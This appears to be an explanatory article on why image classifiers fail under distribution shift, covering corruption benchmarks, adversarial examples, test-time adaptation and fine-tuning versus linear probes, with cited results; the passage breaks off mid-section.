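# Why vision models fail on out-of-distribution inputs, and how adapting the input compares with retraining the model

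## Distribution shift, attacks and the ways to adapt a vision model

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a list. Engineers train it on a large collection of pictures, check its accuracy on pictures held back from the same collection, and then use it on pictures from somewhere else. This mismatch is called distribution shift, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) define in *WILDS* as a difference between the training and test distributions. A picture from the training distribution is in-distribution, and a picture from any other is out-of-distribution (OOD). Accuracy is usually lower on OOD pictures, sometimes much lower. Engineers can respond by training the model further, or by freezing it and changing its input.

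Most classifiers have two parts. A feature extractor, also called an encoder or backbone, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. A head, often a single linear layer, turns the features into one score per class. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes the prediction for an image $x$ as $\hat{y} = h_\omega(f_\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the extractor's weights and $\omega$ is the head's. Pre-training produces $\phi$ and uses nearly all the compute. The head scores a fixed list of classes, so a new task normally needs a new head even when the old features would work well.

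CLIP, a model from OpenAI, can classify images without a trained classification head. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images, so that images and captions had similar vectors only when they matched. To classify an image, the user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs the sentences through the text encoder. The prediction is the class whose sentence vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. The sentence vectors serve as the weights of a linear head, and the user computes them once and reuses them. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task. The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes,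 without using any of its 1.28 million training images. This matched the original ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on all of them. Using the template instead of bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3 points, an early hint that rewording an input can improve performance.

### Three kinds of difficult input

A synthetic corruption is damage that a program does to an existing image without changing its correct label. *Convolutional Visual Prompt for Robust Visual Perception* (Tsai, Mao and Yang, 2023) opens with an example, a photograph of a stop sign with computer-generated fog added. Most work on corruptions uses ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. Their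 fog comes from a fractal algorithm and differs for every image. They discouraged training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure performance on damage that is new to the network. In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP's accuracy visibly degrades from severity 3 under Gaussian noise but only from severity 4 under shot noise. The evaluation leaves out severity 5 because the object is often no longer recognisable, so an average over all five severities includes some error that no adaptation could be expected to remove.

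Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a distribution shift natural only when the images are unmodified. One example is a pencil sketch of a dog given to a classifier that learned dogs from photographs. A more consequential one is a tissue slide from a new hospital. In the Camelyon17 task of Koh and colleagues, a model decides whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 302,436 training patches from three hospitals and 85,054 OOD test patches from a different one. The disease is the same at every hospital, but slides vary with the equipment that produced them, as Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*.

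An attacker can make the classifier mislabel the clean stop sign by adding a faint pattern chosen for that purpose. The result is an adversarial example, which a person may be unable to distinguish from the original.

### The attacker's problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack as an optimisation. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the attacker looks for

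$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $L$ is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value, so the constraint limits the size of each change but lets the attacker change every pixel.

A common cap is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) uses it for nearly all its tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The fraction assumes pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range.

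No formula gives the exact maximum for a deep network, so attackers use gradients to approximate it. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each, pulls the image back inside the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better. This conjecture has good experimental support but is unproven, and isolated, much worse perturbations could still exist. The same formulation also yields a defence, adversarial training, which looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the attacker's maximum on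 average.

Robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, depends on the strength of the attack. A weak attack misses perturbations that would have worked, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a defence can look strong because it was tested against a weak attack. Croce and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who has the weights of the classifier and any helper network and knows what the defence does at test time. An attack built with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack.

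Unlike an adversarial attack, fog occurs independently of the classifier's weak points. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier $f$'s expected accuracy, $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[P(f(c(x))=y)]$, over corruptions $c$ drawn at roughly their real-world frequency. They define adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst small perturbation tailored to that classifier.

### Why one phrase will not do

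Papers on adaptation often start from the claim that vision models are vulnerable to out-of-distribution inputs. The phrase mixes all three problems, and its usage varies from paper to paper. Tsai and colleagues apply it to corruptions and natural shifts and treat adversarial samples separately. Taori and colleagues classify adversarial examples as synthetic distribution shift, along with noise and fog. The name of the dataset ImageNet-A adds to the confusion, because the A stands for "adversarial" but the images are unmodified photographs that were selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

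These distinctions matter because a repair for one problem can seldom be relied on to help with the others. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found little or no transfer of robustness from synthetic to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. The study predates CLIP, so its findings apply to the repairs available in 2020 and may not hold for later ones. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to an attack.

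Defending a model against attacks can sometimes help with distribution shift too, though. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already got around, still made predictions noticeably steadier under ordinary perturbations. Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained models lost less accuracy across neighbouring video frames than their ordinary accuracy would predict. But adversarial training also lowered these models' ordinary accuracy, so on one of the two video datasets the ResNet-50 models trained this way scored, on average, 8.5 points below those trained without it on the hard frames. Whether a gain carries over therefore has to be measured each time. From here on, "distribution shift" means corruption and natural shift but not attacks, and "robust accuracy" means accuracy under attacks of a stated strength.

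### What an engineer can change, and when

Full fine-tuning updates every weight on labelled images from the new task. A linear probe freezes the feature extractor and trains only a new linear head. Adapters are small trainable layers placed between frozen ones, and LoRA adds a trainable low-rank correction to frozen weight matrices.

Prompts do not change the extractor's weights. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and encodes each patch as a vector, or token. A token prompt inserts a few learned vectors among these tokens, while a visual prompt alters the pixels before they are encoded. Xiao and colleagues write the visual prompt as $\tilde{x} = u(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ now stands for the prompt's parameters and the frozen model processes the altered image $\tilde{x}$ like any other. They note that researchers often use the names for token and pixel prompts interchangeably,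 which is unhelpful because only a token prompt requires access to the network's internals.

Each of these can in principle happen before use, with labels, or during use, without them.

| What changes | Before use, with labelled images | During use, with unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Full fine-tuning | MEMO |
| Head | Linear probe | Class prototypes computed from test images |
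| Small parts inside the network | Adapters, LoRA | Batch-normalisation re-estimation, TENT |
| Tokens | Token prompts | Token prompts fitted to test images |
| Pixels | Visual prompts | Visual prompts fitted with a self-supervised loss; removal of an attacker's perturbation |

The table leaves out some intermediate methods, which *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) sorts by the data they need. Domain adaptation takes place before the model is used and needs both the original labelled training data and unlabelled images from the new setting. Test-time training adapts the model during use, but only if the developer included a second, self-supervised task in the original training. Fully test-time adaptation needs only the trained model and the incoming images, so it suits a hospital that has downloaded a model without its training data and has nobody free to annotate slides.

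Three methods that change the model during use will serve as comparisons for prompts:

- Batch-normalisation re-estimation replaces the means and variances of internal activations, which the network stored during training, with values computed from the test images.
- TENT does the same and also adjusts the normalisation layers' scale and shift parameters by gradient descent, so as to lower the entropy of the predictions on each batch of test images.
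- MEMO makes randomly altered copies of a single test image and takes one gradient step on all the weights to lower the entropy of the average prediction over those copies.

Entropy is $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. It is low when nearly all the probability is on one class. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) uses the entropy of the average prediction instead of the average of the entropies, because the entropy of the average is low only when the model's predictions are confident and agree across the copies. A model that labelled one copy "dog" and the next "cat", each with full confidence, would have zero entropy on every copy, but its average prediction would be split between the two classes and so have higher entropy.

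None of this gives the model the correct answers. TENT assumes that confident predictions tend to be correct, and Wang and colleagues did find fewer errors among low-entropy predictions on corrupted images. TENT cut the error on ImageNet-C to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating the statistics alone. But when they applied it to a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, adaptation raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% and made the model more confident in wrong answers. A domain-adaptation method with access to the original labelled data reduced the error on that task to 38.7%.

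Re-estimation barely helps some large pre-trained models and can even hurt them. Schneider and colleagues measured its effect using mean corruption error (mCE), a model's error on ImageNet-C relative to that of the older network AlexNet, where lower is better. For a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet alone, re-estimation lowered mCE from 66.6 to 56.7. For the same architecture pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, mCE fell only from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version it rose from 45.7 to 47.3. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) independently proposed the same basic idea. Standard vision transformers use a different kind of normalisation with no stored statistics, so re-estimation does not apply to them.

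### The costs to compare

Papers on lightweight adaptation often highlight how few parameters are trained. For example, the scale and shift parameters that TENT adjusts make up less than 1% of a model. A small count guarantees small storage per task. Full fine-tuning for twenty tasks requires storing twenty complete models, while using prompts requires storing one model and twenty small files.

Training a token prompt can still take a lot of memory, because the gradient has to pass back through the frozen network. A prompt learned before use adds almost no time to each prediction, but a method that optimises during use must repeat that work for every image or batch. Croce and colleagues tested nine test-time defences against attacks and found that inference took between 2 and 518 times as long as running the underlying model alone.

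Full fine-tuning, adapters and TENT also require access to the model's weights, whereas a visual prompt requires only a way to submit images and some signal for improving the prompt. For models offered through an interface that returns only predictions, Xiao and colleagues describe methods that estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different prompts and comparing the resulting losses, though each estimate requires extra queries.

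## Unadapted models on corrupted, drawn and hard images

The worse a model performs without adaptation, the more it needs adapting. Researchers usually measure unadapted performance on four variants of ImageNet. All four keep ImageNet's class names, so researchers can test an ImageNet classifier on them with its existing head. The images come from very different sources, and a high error rate does not mean the same thing on each variant.

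### The four test sets

ImageNet-C holds 75 damaged copies of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, one for each combination of corruption type and severity, or 3.75 million in all. Hendrycks and Dietterich linked many of the corruptions to physical causes, such as low light for Gaussian noise, camera movement for motion blur, and bit errors for impulse noise. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every image also has slight compression damage.

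*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R (R for "renditions"), which contains 30,000 pictures of objects from 200 ImageNet classes in other media, such as paintings, sculptures and toys. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 50,000 black-and-white sketches collected to match ImageNet's validation set in classes and size.

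ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unmodified photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassified. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose 200 classes among which a mistake would be egregious, such as labelling a Persian cat as a candle. They downloaded photographs of these classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 photographs of each confusion and picked clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 after the cap on repeated confusions, and 80 after the manual selection.

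A ResNet-50 therefore has 100% error on ImageNet-A by construction, and Tsai and colleagues report that figure for theirs. This is not an estimate of how often the network fails on photographs in general, since the filter removed about nine in ten dragonfly pictures. Because the error is already 100%, no change to the network can make its score worse. One adaptation that Tsai and colleagues tried lowered the error on ImageNet-A by 0.11 points, even though it raised the error on ImageNet-R by 5.8 points.

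A DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the ImageNet-A images, classified about 2% of them correctly, so different convolutional networks evidently fail on much the same photographs. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy on ImageNet-A at roughly 90%. Ten times as much training data raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by less than 10%, and adversarial training lowered it.

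### One mCE value by hand

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich make the comparison with AlexNet separately for each one. For a classifier $f$ and a corruption $c$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images misclassified at severity $s$. The mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions, multiplied by 100. Their values for ResNet-50, already multiplied by 100, are:

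| Group | Corruption errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 | 245 |
| Blur | defocus 75, glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 | 322 |
| Weather | snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 | 276 |
| Digital | contrast 71, elastic 85, pixelation 77, JPEG 77 | 310 |

The total is 1,153, and dividing it by 15 gives 76.87. Hendrycks and Dietterich report 76.7, presumably because they averaged before rounding. Tsai and colleagues use 76.87.

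Tsai and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 58.8% of corrupted images correctly at severity 1 and 17.6% at severity 5. Its accuracy averaged 38.1% over all five severities, so an mCE of about 77, which is not a percentage of images, corresponds here to an error rate of about 62%.

Dividing by AlexNet's error also hides how much of a network's lead on clean images disappears under corruption. On clean images, ResNet-50's error is 23.9%, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. ResNet-50 keeps nearly all of that lead only under brightness changes, where its corruption error is 57, and it loses most of the lead under glass blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version of mCE that subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. By that measure, robustness did not improve between AlexNet and ResNet and may have declined.

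### ResNet-50 beside CLIP

Tsai and colleagues report results without adaptation for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and for CLIP ViT-B/32, whose image encoder is a vision transformer that uses 32-by-32-pixel patches.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 76.87 | 77.93 |
| ImageNet-R (error) | 63.83% | 32.09% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (error) | 75.90% | 60.55% |

CLIP makes half as many errors on renditions and a fifth fewer on sketches, but no fewer on corrupted images. It also has no advantage on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where its average error is 58.39%, compared with 58.24% for a small network trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images.

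The comparison is a little unfair to CLIP, because ViT-B/32 is smaller than the CLIP model that matched ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and mCE includes mistakes a model would also make on clean images. Even so, whatever makes CLIP good at drawings does not help it as much under noise, blur and fog. The two models differ in architecture, training data and training objective, so the contrast cannot establish a cause, but it is evidence against an explanation that fits only one row of the table.

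### Texture and other shortcuts

A network can do well on ImageNet by using cues that people would consider incidental. Fur texture, for example, helps separate many animals but is missing from a pencil outline. Wang, Ge and colleagues argue that convolutional networks rely more on fine texture than on the overall structure of an image. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in support. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures of ImageNet images and concluded that classifiers underuse shape. Brendel and colleagues built classifiers with no information about how an image's regions were arranged, and these were still competitive on the ImageNet test set.

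If reliance on texture causes the failures, training that makes texture uninformative should reduce them. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) tests this by passing training images through convolution filters with random weights, which scramble local texture and colour but leave outlines mostly intact. An AlexNet trained this way scored 18.09% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 10.28% for ordinary training. An AlexNet trained on the images with replaced textures scored 17.62%. The method of Wang, Ge and colleagues, which penalises early layers for predicting the class from small regions alone, raised accuracy only from 12.04% to 13.06%.

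These are interventions, so they are better evidence than a correlation. But even with the best of them, AlexNet still misclassified four out of five sketches. Texture also explains only part of the CLIP comparison. A model that relied on shape should do well on sketches and also tolerate blur, which removes fine texture before it removes shape. CLIP's overall mCE provides no evidence of this tolerance to blur.

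Backgrounds are another shortcut. While sorting tens of thousands of candidate photographs for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and wood with nails. Because they were looking at images selected for failure, we cannot infer from their examples how common the problem is. *Stranger Things* (2026) measures a related effect by comparing accuracy on objects with and without their typical neighbours. It tests three generations of DINO, a family of encoders trained without labels, each with a linear probe on top. The accuracy gap grew from 19.3 points for DINOv1 to 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3, despite DINOv3's larger pre-training set of about 1.7 billion images.

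Training the probe on images with objects pasted into other scenes reduced DINOv3's gap to 6.0 points. Training a whole network with a fuller version of this recipe eliminated the gap. *Stranger Things* therefore attributes DINOv3's remaining gap to its frozen features, which a new probe cannot change.

### Sensitivity to particular frequencies

An image can be written as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail, including most texture. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measure a model's dependence on each frequency by taking the Fourier transform of its input gradient. To see why this works, let $g = \nabla_x L$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and let $w_k$ be a wave of frequency $k$ with unit length. Adding a small amount $a$ of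 this wave changes the loss by approximately

$$L(x + a\,w_k) - L(x) \approx a\,\langle g, w_k\rangle.$$

The inner product $\langle g, w_k\rangle$ is the coefficient of $g$ at frequency $k$, so one gradient and one transform give the sensitivity to every frequency. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that models are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, training method and architecture. Adding a penalty during training to change these sensitivities improved accuracy in their robustness tests.

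If this explanation is right, making a model more robust to one corruption can make it less robust to another. Gaussian noise has equal strength at all frequencies on average, but natural images have little energy in fine detail, so the noise obscures fine detail first. A network trained on noisy images should therefore learn to rely on coarse structure, which fog and contrast changes mainly affect. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) cites consistent results, in which training with Gaussian noise made models more robust to that noise but less robust to fog and contrast changes.

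An average such as mCE can hide these differences, so CLIP and ResNet-50 could have nearly equal scores while failing on different corruptions. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises a study by Tu and colleagues of 84 CLIP models, in which the encoder's architecture strongly affected sensitivity to blur. Frequencies are less useful for explaining failures on renditions, because a cartoon dog differs from a photographed one in its proportions as well as its fine detail.

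### Shifted feature statistics

ResNet-50's batch-normalisation layers use statistics stored during training. If fog lowers the contrast of every image, the activations in many channels shift together and the stored statistics no longer match them. Schneider and colleagues treat this as covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the correct label for each input unchanged.

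Their test is to re-estimate these statistics. They combine the mean $\mu_t$ of $n$ test images with the stored mean $\mu_s$:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t.$$

They treat the variance the same way. The number $N$ sets the weight of the training statistics, as if they came from $N$ images. Any fall in error then measures how much of the failure came from outdated statistics.

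For corruptions, that share can be large. With batches of 16 images, Tsai and colleagues found that re-estimation cut the CIFAR-10-C error of their small network from 58.24% to 38.51%. On ImageNet-C it lowered ResNet-50's mCE only from 76.87 to 76.20, and it raised the error from 63.83% to 67.29% on renditions and from 75.90% to 77.98% on sketches. Tsai and colleagues attribute this to the small batches, and sixteen images are few for a task with up to 1,000 classes. It could also be that a corruption shifts the features of all the images in a batch in a similar way, while an oil painting and a plastic toy shift them in different directions. This experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

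Outdated statistics cannot be the whole cause, because CLIP ViT-B/32 stores no such statistics and corruptions hurt it about as much as they hurt ResNet-50. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports that Bao and colleagues found that CLIP's image vectors move closer together as a corruption becomes more severe, both within a class and between classes. CLIP then has smaller differences to use when it compares the image vectors with the sentence vectors. This finding shows where in the model the failure appears, but not why corruption makes the vectors converge.

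### What the training images contained

CLIP may do well on drawings because it trained on many of them. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested this by training new CLIP models without drawings. They started with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether fine texture survived. They then used these labels to build classifiers to sort the rest, with confidence thresholds set so that about 98% of the images accepted into a category belonged there.

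Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the web collection, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The sorting produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on several sets of 57 million images and measured average accuracy on five natural and seven rendition test sets. They also tested on versions of these test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong or doubtful type.

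| Training set (57 million images) | Natural | Renditions | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.88% | 21.98% | 17.81% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% | 40.78% |
| Random web images | 37.62% | 40.66% | 39.58% |

CLIP trained without renditions scored 18.7 points lower on the standard rendition sets and 21.8 points lower on the cleaned ones than CLIP trained on the random sample. Accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The filter also discarded tens of millions of ambiguous images, but their removal does not explain the drop, because the mixed set (middle row) contains none either and training on it recovers all the lost accuracy.

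An earlier study by some of the same researchers had suggested the opposite. They removed web images that closely resembled the test images from CLIP's training data, and CLIP still did well on the test sets. But the new classifiers showed that at least 6.4% of that pruned collection was still renditions, so the training data still contained millions of drawings besides the near-copies that had been removed.

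Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appeared in each set, and they trained only one size of model. Their largest sets had 57 million images, far fewer than the 400 million used for the original CLIP. They expect the result to hold at larger scales because the relative loss stayed about the same from 4 million images to 57 million. A CLIP model trained on photographs alone still recognised some drawings, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Despite these limits, the experiment explains most of CLIP's advantage on renditions and is the strongest evidence for any of the four explanations.

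This account explains corruptions less well. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on web images, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. They searched LAION for the name of each ImageNet-C corruption and related terms, and found images resembling every type. Yet CLIP ViT-B/32 does not beat a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's much cleaner photographs, as it should if exposure were enough. But the search shows only that such images exist, not how many there are or whether they cover the higher severities. Model size may also matter. The web-trained models that Li and colleagues found to do well on ImageNet-C include some much larger than ViT-B/32, and they had further training on ImageNet.

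### Random noise and adversarial examples

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes a mathematical link between a model's errors on noisy images and its vulnerability to deliberate attacks.

Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of an image, and the network misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies, where $\mu$ is below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a standard theorem, implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance

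$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of some input that the network gets wrong. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the clean image lies at exactly this distance from it.

With an error rate of 1% on noisy copies, $r$ is about $2.33\sigma$. The typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, or about $388\sigma$ for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has $d = 150{,}528$. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is. Random noise has to be very long to reach that error, because in so many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one that leads there, whereas an attacker can follow the gradient almost straight to it.

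The argument applies only if the model misclassifies some noisy copies of each image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* finds many such errors for most images in the CIFAR test set, even for models trained on noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a related proof that, for some simple datasets, any classification error guarantees adversarial perturbations of a size proportional to $d^{-1/2}$.

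The formula gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, which may be much closer, so a network that withstands random noise can still be open to attack. Reducing the error rate in noise from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the limit only from $2.33\sigma$ to $4.75\sigma$, so even an excellent score on noisy images is weak evidence that a network can resist an attacker.

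The theorem also does not extend to other kinds of shift, such as fog or drawings, because it concerns Gaussian noise added to pixels and Euclidean distance between images. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* cites an argument that robustness to additive attacks is unrelated to robustness to rotations and translations.

### The strongest models of 2025 and 2026

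Adaptation methods are still often tested on ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-B/32, but these models are no longer close to the best available. *Perception Encoder* (2025) claims that its model, PE-Core, has state-of-the-art zero-shot classification among encoders trained on captions. *IronViT* (2026) compares newer encoders with PE-Core and SigLIP2, which is also trained on captions, on ImageNet and its V2, Sketch, R and A variants. PE-Core and SigLIP2 still had the best average zero-shot results in September 2026.

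*DINOv3* (2025) reports similarly strong results for a model trained without captions. A linear probe on its frozen features scored 10 points higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet-R and 6 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch. It roughly matched the caption-trained encoders on both sets, did slightly worse than PE-Core on ImageNet-A, and beat all of them on ImageNet-C. Captions are evidently not necessary for robustness to drawings, which agrees with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' emphasis on the training images.

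High scores on the old sets may partly reflect familiarity with their contents. LAION-C, the replacement that Li and colleagues built, applies six artificial distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, for instance, and another covers it with small stickers cut from other images. The task has 16 broad classes. Average accuracy over all distortions and severities was:

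| Model or observer | LAION-C accuracy |
|---|---|
| EVA-G, a large vision transformer | 67.5% |
| Best human observer | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average human observer | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% |

The images are hard, but training on the same distortions raised one large CLIP-based model's accuracy from about 57% to 88%. The 19 human observers saw each image for only 2.5 seconds, so their scores do not show the limit of human ability.

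Models and people also succeeded on different images. The best human beat every model on mosaics, but EVA-G scored 53.4% on images covered with stickers, where the best human scored 35.7%. At the highest severity, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models identify it from what remains of the background. Relying on the background fails on ImageNet-A photographs but can raise the score here, so a high score on LAION-C does not show that a model recognises the object itself.

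*AdaLoop* (2026) tests current multimodal models, including successors to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 24 visual tasks such as jigsaw completion, point counting and mental folding. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but its score still fell 12 points, from 92.6% in-distribution to 80.6% out-of-distribution. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. These scores are not comparable with accuracy on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-C, because the tasks involve spatial reasoning more than naming objects.

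## Full fine-tuning against a linear probe under distribution shift

CLIP's advantage on drawings comes mostly from the drawings in its pre-training data, so training it further on a narrower collection may reduce that advantage. Full fine-tuning carries this risk because it changes the pre-trained features, whereas a linear probe leaves them unchanged. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* and found that fine-tuning was usually more accurate on images from the training distribution and less accurate on shifted ones.

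### The ten test sets

Kumar and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on ten shifted ones. The shifted test sets for CIFAR-10 are STL, a separate collection that shares nine of its classes, and CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation of CIFAR-10. Living-17 and Entity-30 have broad classes whose members change between training and testing. For example, a model might learn "bear" from black bears and sloth bears, then have to recognise brown bears and polar bears. DomainNet contains the same objects in several styles, and FMoW contains satellite images from different continents. The other four test sets are variants of ImageNet, including ImageNetV2, a re-creation of its original test set.

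They used CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and a ResNet-50 for everything else. For CIFAR-10, Living-17 and Entity-30, the ResNet-50 was pre-trained on unlabelled ImageNet images with MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method. For DomainNet it was pre-trained on CLIP's captioned images, and for FMoW on unlabelled satellite images. They chose the learning rates by accuracy on held-out in-distribution images and used the shifted images only for the final test.

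| Training images | Shifted test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% |
| Entity-30 | Other members of the 30 classes | 60.7% | 63.2% |
| Living-17 | Other members of the 17 classes | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, paintings, clip art | 55.5% | 79.7% |
| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% |
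| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 27.8% | 45.7% |
| Average | | 59.3% | 66.2% |

Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in-distribution, compared with 82.9% for the linear probe, but scored about 7 points lower than the probe on shifted images. It beat the probe on only two of the shifted sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, both of which closely imitate the training distribution.

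Most of the 7-point gap comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On the other seven test sets, the probe leads by only 1.2 points on average, partly because it does badly on CIFAR-10.1. The probe leads fairly consistently, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the choice of test sets.

### Why the head and the features stop matching

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network, $f(x) = v^\top B x$. The matrix $B$ is the feature extractor, which turns an input with $d$ numbers into $k$ features, and the vector $v$ is the head. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the correct answers, the training loss is $\|XB^\top v - Y\|^2$, and its gradient with respect to the feature extractor is

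$$\nabla_B = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

Every row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. For a direction $u$ perpendicular to all of them, $Xu = 0$, so training never changes the features $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along input directions in the span of the training data.

However, the same head applies to every input, and during fine-tuning it adjusts to the changed features. It ends up fitting the new features in the directions the training data covers, but inputs in other directions keep their old features, which no longer match the head. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. A linear probe avoids the mismatch because it leaves all the features unchanged.

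Their theorem makes several assumptions beyond the linear network:

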